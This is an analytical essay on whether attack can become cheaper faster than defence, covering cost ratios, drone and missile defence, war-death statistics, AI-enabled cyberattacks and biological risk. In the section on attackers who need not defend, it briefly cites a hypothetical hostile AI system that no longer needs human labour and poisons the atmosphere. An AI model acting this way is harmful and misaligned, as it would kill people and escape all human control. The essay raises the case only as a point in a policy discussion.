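# Whether attack can become cheap faster than defence

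## What it means for attack or defence to be cheaper

The offence-defence balance describes how easy it is to carry out a given kind of attack compared with defending against it. The idea comes from the study of war between states, where attack meant taking an opponent's territory. Writers on cybersecurity, missile defence, drones and biological weapons have since adopted it, often to ask what happens when a new technology makes attacking cheaper. Defence may get cheaper at the same rate, or a gap may open between the two costs.

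Suppose that an attack which cost $1 million last year costs $10,000 today. Is the target less safe?

Besides those two prices, the answer depends on the cost of stopping the attack, the budgets of the two sides and the value of the target. An attacker with $1 million a year to spend can now try a hundred times a year instead of once. If the target's owner can stop each attempt for $1,000, the yearly bill is $100,000 and the target is probably about as safe as it was. If stopping each attempt costs $100,000, the bill is $10 million. An electricity company might pay that to keep a power station running, but not to protect a storage shed.

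The attacker's budget matters as much as the defender's. A gang with $50,000 could not afford the old attack but can mount the new one five times. A government that could always afford $1 million, but held back because it feared retaliation, may do nothing differently. *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) raises this objection to the usual cost comparisons in missile defence, which assume that the attacker knows what it would cost to overwhelm the defence, wants to spend the money, and has no more pressing use for it.

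The value of a target limits what its owner will pay to protect it. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes $10,000 worth of drones that can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy will buy any countermeasure that costs less than the carrier, so losing the carrier is the upper bound on the damage, not the likely result. Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defence officer, reasons similarly about single shots in Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*. He grants that firing a Patriot interceptor at a $500 drone is unsustainable, but argues that the interceptor's cost should be compared with the loss it prevents, and $4 million is cheap next to a $13 billion carrier. That comparison is fair if the shot saves the ship, but few single drones would sink a carrier, and 3,250 interceptors cost as much as the carrier itself.

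### The balance as a ratio of spending

Much of the modern literature goes back to a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, published a year after George Quester's book on offence and defence in the international system. Jervis put two questions under one heading. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

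Whether a dollar buys more attack than defence is a separate question from whether striking first brings an advantage. Two countries whose aircraft stand in the open on runways have a strong reason to strike first, even if a dollar buys as much defence as attack. A fraudulent email costs almost nothing to send, but the sender gains nothing by acting before the victim, who was never going to attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) follows the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann in treating first-strike advantage as a separate concept and using "balance" only for the effect of spending.

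Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that the reward for striking first grows as conquest gets easier. Suppose a surprise attack turns a side's 1:2 inferiority in forces into a 2:1 superiority. This decides the war if an attacker needs only 1.5:1 to conquer, but achieves little if it needs 3:1.

In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, set out the standard way to define the offence-defence balance by cost. It is the ratio of offensive to defensive investment that an attacker needs to win. If a state must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann's 1998 definition looks nearly the same. They divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

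Garfinkel and Dafoe point out a difference between the two definitions that is easy to miss. If the balance is simply 3:1, an attacker needs at least $6 million to beat a $2 million defence and at least $300 million to beat a $100 million one. Nothing in the definition justifies that. Glaser and Kaufmann tie the ratio to what the defender has actually deployed, so it can be 3:1 for a small army and 5:1 for a large one. Both definitions also treat an attack as either succeeding or failing, which suits the capture of a capital better than a year of cyberattacks on a power grid. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead use a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success from what each side invests.

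*Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) describes two ways technology can shift the ratio. A new kind of weapon can make an old strategy cheaper, as cannon did for attacks on castles, which had previously required a long siege or an assault across the moat. Or an existing weapon can become cheaper to produce. If tanks favour the attacker, cheaper tanks favour the attacker more. Lynn-Jones also imagines how an army might measure the balance. Each year, at a training ground, it would give a defending commander a fixed sum to buy forces at current prices, and give the attacking commander increasing sums until the attack won, say, 90 percent of the time. The attacker's final sum would be the balance for that year, and the army could repeat the exercise at several force sizes to see whether the answer changed. Whether real conflicts allow any such measurement is disputed.

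Van Evera uses "offence-dominant" wherever conquest is easier than usual, because attacking is almost never easier than defending in absolute terms. Lynn-Jones would reserve the term for very large advantages. For a question about money, it is more useful to call a technology or contest offence-dominant if a unit of spending buys more for the attacker, and defence-dominant if it buys more for the defender.

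### Unit, marginal and total cost

Analysts of missile defence usually invert Lynn-Jones's fraction. *Cost of space-based laser ballistic missile defense*, an analysis of orbiting lasers under President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, defines the cost-exchange ratio as the defender's cost of destroying one missile divided by the attacker's cost of deploying one more. A ratio above 1 favours the attacker. Lynn-Jones's 3:1 would correspond to a cost-exchange ratio of about 0.33, provided that each side's last dollar achieves as much as its first.

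"Cost" can mean several things here. One is unit cost, the price of a single weapon. Newspapers report this figure, as when the US Navy fired $2 million Standard Missile-2 interceptors at $2,000 Houthi drones over the Red Sea. Wes Rumbaugh, a missile defence analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues in the center's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* that this comparison is misleading, because a ship carries the missiles its crew loaded in port, mostly for harder targets than drones, and a cheaper short-range weapon would protect the ship but not the merchant vessels around it. The ratio also depends heavily on which weapons are compared. It is 1,000 to 1 for the Red Sea pair, but across US budget documents for 2024, defensive missiles cost on average only about twice as much as offensive ones.

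Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of attack or defence, including whatever it takes to make that unit work. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, made it a formal test for missile defence, which had to be "cost effective at the margin". This meant that the United States had to be able to add defence cheaply enough to leave the Soviet Union no incentive to add missiles. Marginal cost is the right cost for predicting an arms race because it is what each side would pay for the next round.

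Total cost covers everything, including research, radars, buildings and years of operation, and it can favour a different side than marginal cost does. For example, a radar network might cost $1 billion and guide $100,000 interceptors, each of which reliably destroys a $150,000 missile. The defender then spends less than the attacker on each additional missile. Against 1,000 missiles, however, the defender has spent $1.1 billion in total and the attacker $150 million, and the totals are not equal until the attacker has bought 20,000 missiles. A government should compare total costs when deciding whether to build the network, and marginal costs if it already owns one.

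Donohue (1994), in *Star Wars*, recounts a study of the Strategic Defense Initiative at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and insists on counting defence and offence costs on the same basis, so that an analyst who leaves military construction out of one side's costs ordinarily leaves it out of the other's. Marginal cost also changes with production volume. On a 90 percent learning curve, each doubling of total production cuts the cost of a unit by 10 percent, so three doublings bring it to about 73 percent of its starting level. The cost-exchange ratio also depends on how much protection the defender wants, and is nearly meaningless unless that level is stated. The RAND team's estimates ran from 1.5 to 5.8, with the higher values for stricter goals such as protecting 90 percent of the value under attack.

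### Three senses in which costs can be linked

People who call the costs of attack and defence "linked" may have any of three things in mind.

- **Shared inputs.** Both sides buy the same things, such as computing power, motors or skilled labour, so a fall in the price of those things makes attack and defence cheaper together.
- **Defender's response.** Defenders react to cheaper attack, by spending more or changing their methods, until their losses return to a tolerable level. What stays steady here is the damage. The defence bill may rise a great deal.
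- **Fixed ratio.** Each dollar of attack takes the same number of dollars to offset, whether the attacker spends a thousand or a billion. Lynn-Jones's 3:1 takes this for granted.

An example shows the difference between them. Suppose a depot is worth $2 million a year to its owner. Before prices change, an enemy spends $100,000 a year on $1,000 drones, any of which could wreck the depot, and the owner stops each one with a $500 interceptor.

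| Situation | Price of a drone | Cost to stop one | Enemy spends | Cost to stop all | Defence per dollar of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1,000 | $500 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0.50 |
| Only drones get cheaper | $100 | $500 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $5.00 |
| Same prices, richer enemy | $100 | $500 | $1 million | $5 million | $5.00 |
| Both get cheaper, small raids | $100 | $50 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0.50 |
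| Both get cheaper, large raids | $100 | $50, then $200 | $1 million | $1.85 million | $1.85 |

When only drones get cheaper, perhaps because interceptors need a costly seeker that drones do without, there is no link through shared inputs, and the owner's bill rises tenfold to $500,000. The link through the defender's response still holds, because the depot is worth far more than that, so the owner pays and no drone gets through.

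Now the enemy spends ten times as much at the same prices. Each dollar of drones still costs $5 to offset, as it did for the smaller raids. Although this ratio hasn't changed, the defence now fails, because the owner would have to spend $5 million a year to save a depot worth $2 million and would do better to give it up.

In the last two rows, both sides use the same motors and batteries, which fall to a tenth of their old price. Small raids cost no more to stop than they did at the start. In large raids, the interceptors begin to chase the same drones, and the owner needs four interceptors for each drone beyond the first 1,000. Both sides still pay the same prices for the same parts, but the average cost of offsetting a dollar of the attacker's spending rises from $0.50 to $1.85 because the ratio of interceptors to drones is no longer fixed.

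None of these rows shows costs diverging in the full sense, where the ratio keeps growing or shrinking over time. The jump from $0.50 to $5 happened once. If drones fell to $10 the next year and $1 the year after, while interceptors stayed at $500, the costs would be diverging, and soon no depot would be worth defending against an enemy who kept spending.

### Four views of the question

*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* argues that defenders adapt, so cheaper attack leads to more or different defence rather than a lasting rise in losses. Others think attack can become cheap faster than defence can follow. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sees such an asymmetry in biology, though one that later technology might reverse. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the answer depends on how much both sides spend, since the same growth in investment can help the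 attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the idea of a single balance because the ratio between attack and defence changes with the attacker's goal, the opponent and the terrain.

The first two views differ on whether an adequate defence arrives in time and costs less than what it protects is worth. Garfinkel and Dafoe's disagreement is about scale, since a ratio measured at one level of spending may be wrong at ten times that level. The Forum essay disputes how well any answer for one contest applies to the next. In its invented example, an invader who wants half of a mountainous country faces a ratio of 3:1, and one who wants all of it faces 1:1, because the small population cannot cover the whole territory.

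## The view that defenders adapt and the costs stay linked

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), Maxwell Tabarrok argued from history that technological revolutions have left the balance between attack and defence roughly unchanged. Tabarrok's *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* (2024) adds a mechanism in which defenders respond when attack becomes cheaper.

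According to the first essay, the balance between attack and defence stays steady, while according to the second, it can shift a long way and the damage stays steady. If defenders always spend enough to keep their losses down, only the amount they spend, and not their steady losses, could show whether attack has become cheaper relative to defence.

### Cheap computers and cheap genomes

Computing that cost $10 million in the 1970s now costs about $1. Tabarrok suggests that many people in the 1970s would have expected a computer security disaster if they had known that lone criminals would one day carry more computing power than IBM had ever produced. Yet in 2023 viruses and ransomware still threatened only a small share of online business, and no government had gained a decisive advantage over the others. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020,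 or nearly fivefold in total, which Tabarrok finds in line with the growth of the economy and its online share.

Before AI models could find software flaws, attackers seldom lacked computing power. To break into a network, they needed a flaw in its software and someone skilled enough to find and use it, and a faster computer supplied neither. The cost of an attack therefore probably fell by much less than the cost of computing. AI models that find flaws themselves turn computing power into skilled work, so the earlier decades are weak evidence about the effect of cheap computing now.

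The calm also depends on what people chose to put online. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* points out that people don't build valuable things where they expect others to capture or destroy them. If online payments had remained easy to rob, shops would have stayed offline, and ransomware would still have threatened only a small part of a much smaller internet. Another commenter suggests tracking security spending as a share of total computing spending instead of counting attacks. Tabarrok's budget figure is roughly this kind of evidence, but it covers only one buyer.

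Tabarrok makes a similar argument from biology, saying that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude with no noticeable change in biological attacks. The fall is closer to five orders of magnitude, from $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. But attacks have stayed rare. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. *From pandemics to preparedness* has a different count, of 33 attacks from 1970 to 2019.

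But sequencing only reads a genome. An attacker also has to make a pathogen, grow it and spread it. A LessWrong commenter also notes that sequencing had been affordable for only about eight years when Tabarrok wrote. A terrorist group can't buy sequencing at a thousand times its budget or at a hundred times, so most of the fall in price can't show whether cheaper sequencing leads to more attacks.

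### War deaths since 1400

Tabarrok's longest record is a graph of war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The death rate varies widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. Tabarrok asks how any theory of the balance between attack and defence could explain similar death rates in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, and in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft. No technology since 1650 has pushed the rate far outside its earlier range.

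Most of the graph comes from a catalogue by the political scientist Peter Brecke, who gathered estimates from historical studies of political conflicts that killed at least 32 people in a year. According to Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run*, Brecke tried to count both soldiers and civilians, and to include deaths from disease and starvation as well as fighting. He calls the catalogue unfinished, and it is least complete for the distant past and for places outside Europe. Where Brecke found no estimate of a conflict's deaths, Our World in Data enters 32.

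The graph's vertical axis is logarithmic, so the step from 2 deaths per 100,000 people to 20 is as tall as the step from 20 to 200. Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked* gives about 150 for the Thirty Years' War, 90 for the First World War, 200 for the Second and 2 for the year 2000. In a world of eight billion people, a rate of 2 would mean 160,000 deaths a year, and 200 would mean 16 million. Both rates fall within a band that looks stable on the graph, but for anyone worried about catastrophe, the size of the swings matters more than the average they return to. The scale also flattens improvements, as the World Economic Forum's *War is killing fewer people than ever before* (2015) warns about the twentieth-century fall in death rates.

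Most of the statistical work agrees with Tabarrok that there is no trend, with some complications. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found no trend in the number of large wars over the last 500 years. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) shows that the relative calm after the Second World War is typical of a process with a constant risk of large wars. The same process gives a 43 percent chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War within a century. Martelloni, Di Patti and Bardi (2018), in *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years*, used Brecke's own catalogue and concluded that wars have become less frequent relative to population but more destructive. By contrast, *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds that battle deaths have been lower since the Second World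 War when adjusted for population, though the raw numbers show no decline.

A record without a trend can still be a poor guide to the worst cases. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average death toll of a war is at least one and a half times the average in the historical data, because the largest wars contribute much of the true average but are so rare that a few centuries contain few of them. A graph of past wars also can't show which weapons are possible but have not been built. The essayist Gwern, in a comment on Tabarrok's essay, gives the example of nuclear bombs with a yield of several gigatons, which appear to be feasible but which governments have not built because they have no practical use for them.

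Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replied that war deaths do not measure the balance, a more basic difficulty that would remain even if the dead were counted perfectly. The balance describes a pair of opponents and usually a particular territory, whereas the graph totals deaths across the whole world. The theory also does not predict a simple relation between the balance and deaths. States should fight more often when attack has the advantage, but their wars should last longer when defence has it, and longer wars can kill more people. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns strongly favoured the defender, and the death rate reached one of its peaks.

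*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reaches a similar result with a formal model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. A large defensive advantage keeps the peace at low cost. A large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be short and small. The longest and most destructive wars occur when the balance is between these extremes. The balance could therefore shift from one side of that middle range to the other without changing the death rate.

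O'Keefe prefers to look at territory. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30 percent of the world's land, and O'Keefe is 99 percent confident that the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1 percent. This suggests a long-term shift in favour of conquest, although writing, railways and tax offices also help a government hold a continent. O'Keefe also argued that the worst wars have been getting deadlier. Vasco Grilo replied that the peak death rate rose between centuries three times after 1400 but also fell twice, a pattern too mixed to establish a trend, and O'Keefe later wrote that this had changed his mind significantly.

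Ben Stewart, another commenter on Tabarrok's essay, lists technologies that plainly did shift the balance. Castles favoured defenders until cannon could break them. Machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders again in the First World War, and tanks later helped the attacker. If the graph shows no lasting effect from any of these, it most likely measures something else, such as how many deaths a nation will accept before it gives up. Stewart does accept a weaker version of Tabarrok's conclusion, that shifts in the balance do not dominate how often states fight or how many people die when they do. This part of the historical argument seems right, but it covers only wars. The commenter Marcel D adds that fast-firing guns and explosives have enormously increased how many people one person can kill in a given time, which a graph of world war deaths would barely show.

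### The cheapest substitute sets the price

The second essay begins with a failed forecast. In the early 2000s, many books and documentaries predicted that dwindling oil supplies would bring down industrial civilisation. Oil reached a record price in 2008, but civilisation did not collapse. The forecasters had extrapolated the price of oil while assuming that its buyers would behave as before.

Suppose the price of oil rises from $100 to $200 a barrel. A plastics manufacturer that can replace a barrel of oil with $150 of vegetable oil will switch, so it loses $50 per barrel instead of $100. Buyers pay at most the new price of oil, and those with cheaper substitutes pay less.

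The bound for the carrier threatened by $10,000 of drones is the ship's value, $10 billion. If guns and jammers can stop the drones for $200 million, the navy buys them and has spent 2 percent of the bound. If the only defence that works costs $9 billion, the navy buys that. The carrier survives in both cases, but the navy spends $20,000 for each dollar of drones in the first and $900,000 in the second. The bound limits the damage, but it doesn't keep the two sides' costs close.

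The example also treats the attack as certain. If the navy puts the chance of an attack at 5 percent over the ship's life, even a perfect countermeasure is worth only $500 million. The navy would still buy the $200 million system, but it would refuse the $9 billion one and accept the 5 percent chance of losing the ship. Cheap drones raise that chance, because far more groups can spend $10,000 than can afford a submarine.

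Moreover, the bound applies to one ship at a time. An attacker who sinks a carrier for $10,000 can sink its replacement for another $10,000. After a loss or two, the navy might give up carriers and rely on submarines and land-based aircraft. This substitution, like the one in the oil example, would keep later losses low. But the navy would still lose whatever carriers did better, and a count of sunken ships would not include that loss.

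Tabarrok's argument refutes a common kind of forecast, which assumes that a cheap new weapon will face today's targets and that nobody will react. But the argument gives no reason to think that the reaction will be cheap.

### Attackers who must also defend

In the first essay, Tabarrok tentatively offers another explanation for stability, which is that nearly everyone who attacks must also defend. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to secure their own systems. In economic terms, attack and defence are complements, meaning that each is worth less without the other. If a new tank makes invasion easy, a country that uses it to seize a province must then hold the province against an enemy with the same tanks.

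Holding territory can cost more than taking it. The United States won almost every battle in Iraq and Afghanistan, but a commenter on LessWrong puts the cost of those wars at $8 trillion over 20 years, more than three times what the two countries' economies produced in that time.

The need to defend restrains only attackers who have something to lose. Wei Dai, replying to Tabarrok, points out that someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon is not also a defender. David Manheim concludes that if this restraint explains past stability, biological weapons deserve more worry than before, because it doesn't apply to people who would use them this way. O'Keefe extends the point to a hostile AI system that no longer needed human labour, which could poison the atmosphere without much danger to itself, while people would need sealed buildings to survive. Criminal hackers have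 a little to lose, since they have a few servers of their own to protect, compared with the thousands of machines in a hospital.

Having to both attack and defend doesn't guarantee that states will be cautious either. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* describes a hypothetical country that must spend $3 to overcome each dollar of its rival's defence, but $6 to stop each dollar of its rival's attack. Both are expensive, but defending costs twice as much as attacking, so the country has a reason to strike first.

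### When defenders cannot adapt

Tabarrok's mechanism holds up better than the historical argument. Defenders do respond to cheaper attack, and the more they stand to lose, the more they can afford to spend on a response. But the mechanism works only if the defender survives long enough to respond and can pay for an effective countermeasure.

The second essay's own example of assassination shows that defenders can take time to adapt. In the nineteenth century guns were inaccurate at long range, so an assassin had to get close to a president. Accurate rifles allowed a shot from half a kilometre away, and the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. These are good countermeasures, but John F. Kennedy was in an open car when a rifleman killed him in 1963.

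Faster attacks make delays in defence more dangerous. In a comment on Tabarrok's essay, finm imagines defenders who always take the same time to repair a newly found software flaw, because people have to approve and install the fix. A two-week delay hardly matters if attackers need a year to exploit the flaw, but it decides the outcome if they need only a day. Finm is not sure that this describes real computer security, but the logic applies wherever machines speed up the attack and people still set the pace of the defence.

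A temporary advantage can also be enough to end the contest. O'Keefe notes that many states have destroyed or permanently subjugated others. The conquerors may later have lost their advantage and had to defend themselves, but this did not help the people they had conquered.

Most losses are not permanent, though some last long enough to matter. Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the equilibrium* (2026) includes the observation, prompted by the wars in Ukraine and Iran, that many economies depend on a small number of refineries, factories and export facilities. Drones can destroy these one after another, and some would take years, perhaps more than a decade, to rebuild. Having so few targets also helps the defender, because a government can concentrate its protection on them. But it has to do so before the first raid, because countermeasures bought afterwards can't save the sites already destroyed.

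Whether a defence is affordable depends on how many people need it. A government will spend almost any amount to protect a president from drones, so presidents may remain about as safe as they are now. It cannot give the same protection to every local judge or journalist, even though a drone costing a few hundred dollars that can kill a president can also kill them.

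## The view that attack can become cheap faster than defence

Writers who expect the two costs to separate give several reasons why defenders may adapt too late or find the countermeasure too expensive.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI often favours attack over defence. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They apply this claim to biological weapons and to attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. They consider frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, more resilient.

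In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) assume that AI in itself favours neither side, but they think attackers usually need less planning and coordination than defenders. One person with a widely available tool can make a fake video, while stopping its spread takes detection software, cooperation between platforms and constant updating.

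### One gap is enough

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defenders of infrastructure have to fix every flaw, while an attacker has to find only one they missed. Suppose a water company has 1,000 devices on its network, and its staff secure each one with 99.9 percent reliability. There is still a 63 percent chance that at least one device is open, and an intruder may need only one. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, adds that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI across their whole attack surface (all the points at which a target can be attacked), while attackers can still afford to use it against one part.

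In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones describes a similar weakness in the whole economy. He treats production as a chain of tasks, so strengthening one link achieves little, but breaking one can do great damage. AI's benefits may therefore arrive slowly and its dangers quickly.

This mechanism makes defence expensive, but it doesn't make the ratio of defence costs to attack costs grow. If securing a device and probing a device both become ten times cheaper, the water company still has 1,000 devices to secure and the intruder still needs only one. The ratio grows only if the company keeps adding devices. Corsi and colleagues expect the attacker's advantage to grow as the number of exposed points grows.

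The advantage can also shift to the defender once an intruder is inside. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that defenders design their own networks, can monitor them, and can make an attacker get through every layer of protection. An intruder who has to pass five checks, with an even chance at each, succeeds about 3 percent of the time.

### Defence that arrives late

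Defenders often can't build a countermeasure until they know what the attack is. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that an engineered pathogen would spread while researchers were still developing a cure. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, argues that companies can no longer count on having some time to repair a software flaw after it becomes public.

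A delay in producing a countermeasure doesn't change the cost ratio once the countermeasure exists, but it does more harm the more often new attacks appear. If defenders always need six months to respond, and a new kind of attack appears every five years, they are exposed for a tenth of the time. With a new kind every year, they are exposed half the time. With one every six months, they are always exposed, even if every countermeasure works and is cheap.

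In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes vulnerabilities that open when someone discovers an easy way to cause enormous destruction, and close when stopping it becomes reasonably affordable. If no protection is possible, which Bostrom thinks may be true of nuclear weapons, the vulnerability stays open unless people lose the ability to make the weapon. Unless attack speeds up further, late defence becomes a permanent disadvantage only when no protection is possible.

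### Steps that stay slow

Some defensive work may not get cheaper when computing does. An engineer has to approve a change to a power station's control software, because a faulty one could shut the station down. A factory has to build interceptors, and researchers running a vaccine trial have to wait for the volunteers' immune systems to respond.

AI can even add to the slow work of defence. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a language model can write a plausible but false report of a software flaw in seconds, while a human expert may need hours or days to reject it. The paper cites research estimating that this kind of attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the lack of a standard way to check the quality of AI tools makes it hard for defenders to adopt them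 where reliability is essential. Attackers, by contrast, can use a tool that often fails.

To calculate how slow work affects the cost ratio, suppose an attack and the defence against it each cost $1,000 today. The cost of the attack and 80 percent of the cost of the defence fall tenfold every year. The other 20 percent, or $200, pays for slow work whose price doesn't change.

After two years the cost of the attack has fallen from $1,000 to $10. The cost of the defence has fallen from $1,000 to $208, made up of $200 for slow work and $8 for everything else. The defender used to spend $1 to offset each dollar of attack and now spends $20.80. After three years the figure is about $201.

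If *s* is the share of the defence cost that stays slow, the ratio after *t* years is

(1 − *s*) + *s* × 10^*t*.

The ratio stays at 1 if *s* is zero, but for any larger *s* the second term eventually dominates and the ratio grows tenfold a year. Reducing the slow share only delays this growth. Removing nine-tenths of the slow work, which cuts the share from 20 percent to 2 percent, means the ratio reaches 21 after three years instead of two.

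Defenders can also remove slow work later. Suppose that after two years they automate three-quarters of it, and its price falls by the same factor as the price of the work already automated. The cost of defence falls from $208 to $59.50, and the ratio falls from about 21 to about 6. A year later the ratio is back up to 51, because the remaining $50 of slow work still costs $50. To hold the ratio steady, defenders would also have to make the slow work ten times cheaper every year.

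They would have a strong reason to try, because slow work grows from 20 percent of the cost of defence at the start to 71 percent after one year and 96 percent after two. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that the main benefit of past automation in the United States came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The gap in this example is far wider because it assumes a tenfold yearly fall in cost.

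### Attackers have slow steps too

The example also assumes that the attacker has no slow work, which is rarely realistic. A criminal gang has to launder its ransom, an army has to manufacture its drones, and a terrorist group has to grow its pathogen. The table shows what the defender pays to offset each dollar of attack when some of the attacker's costs also stay fixed. Every row starts at $1.00.

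| Share of defence cost that stays slow | Share of attack cost that stays slow | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | $2.80 | $20.80 | $200.80 |
| 5% | None | $1.45 | $5.95 | $50.95 |
| 2% | None | $1.18 | $2.98 | $20.98 |
| 20% | 5% | $1.93 | $3.50 | $3.94 |
| 20% | 20% | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 5% | 20% | $0.52 | $0.29 | $0.25 |

If even 5 percent of the attack cost stays slow, the ratio never goes above 4, which is the defender's slow share divided by the attacker's. The ratio rises for a while and then levels off. It keeps rising only if the attack has no slow step, or if attackers keep automating their slow steps faster than defenders do. When the attacker has the larger slow share, as in the last row, cheap computing helps the defender.

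The attacks most likely to keep getting cheaper faster than defence are therefore those made almost entirely of software, but even for these the evidence is mixed. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in contests where each team attacks the other's computers while keeping its own running. It found that the two sides performed almost equally well when defenders had to keep their services available, which suggests that attackers have little advantage in the fast part of the work. But the slow steps matter most here, and the paper recommends adding realistic obstacles of this kind, such as staged approval of fixes, to later tests. Its result therefore doesn't show how much such steps slow defenders down.

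### More attackers and more targets

In the first calculation, defence gets cheaper too. A company that faces one attack a year pays $208 after two years instead of $1,000, so it is better off even though the ratio has worsened 21-fold. It is worse off only if attackers use their savings to attack more often. An enemy who still spends $1,000 can now afford 100 attacks, and stopping them all at $208 each costs $20,800. (Some defences avoid this multiplication, since repairing a software flaw once stops every later attempt to use it.)

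Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that computer crime will grow as AI makes attacks cheaper. They think vulnerable companies have long outnumbered the skilled people able to attack them, so criminals left many alone as not worth their time. If an attack on a small accounting firm takes $20,000 of skilled labour and brings in $5,000 on average, criminals have no reason to attempt it, and the firm reasonably spends little on security. If AI cuts the labour to $2,000, the same firm becomes a profitable target. Many companies are poorly placed to respond, as only 32 percent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

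The victim's losses also don't shrink along with the attacker's costs. The WannaCry worm of 2017 locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers for ransom. Murphy and Stone put the economic losses at more than $4 billion, though victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. Cheaper attacks let criminals profit from smaller gains, and the losses to victims may be thousands of times larger than those gains.

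Successful attacks can become more frequent even if attackers and defenders speed up equally. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model software flaws as a queue in which each flaw waits until a defender repairs it or an attacker exploits it. When new flaws, attacks and repairs all come four times as fast, the number of waiting flaws stays the same, but successful attacks rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time because attackers still exploit about 41 percent of the new flaws. If repairs don't speed up, successful attacks reach 13.23, or about 66 percent of new flaws. When both sides speed up equally, the rise lasts only if AI keeps producing extra flaws. If AI only finds existing flaws sooner, the rise is temporary.

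Bostrom is more concerned with attackers who don't want money. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would use such a bomb out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, even if it did them great harm. Bostrom calls people willing to destroy civilisation in this way the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people.

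If 10,000 specialists can build a weapon, and one person in a million would use it, the chance that any of the specialists would use it is about 1 percent. If anyone can build it, about 8,000 people worldwide would use it. Stopping each one may be no harder than before, but the police would have to stop thousands of them, and they can't deter people who don't mind dying.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that this number isn't fixed. He argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create many of these people, so governments could reduce their number by opposing totalitarianism. Bostrom doubts that this would help much, and guesses that halving the number would lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. If a single attacker is enough, 4,000 are nearly as dangerous as 8,000. But while a new technology is confined to a few laboratories,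 screening their staff could remove most of the danger.

### Losses that come before adaptation

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

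Bostrom compares two weapons that five semi-skilled people could each make in a year. One is a bulky nuclear bomb with a yield of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive in a world with such bombs, and after the first explosion governments could hunt for the materials and the builders. The other is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release. He thinks the pathogen would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

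Both weapons take the same effort, and the defence against the pathogen might even be cheaper in the long run, but the defenders don't get a second chance. Losses on this scale don't change the cost ratio, but they can turn a delay of months into a permanent defeat. This is the most serious objection to Tabarrok's argument that defenders adapt, because it applies even if he is right about every attack that people survive.

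Waiting for a clear warning is also risky. Bostrom notes that governments took decades to agree on even limited nuclear disarmament, although everyone accepted that the danger was real. If a blog post explained how to turn a new biological result into a weapon, governments might have only days to respond.

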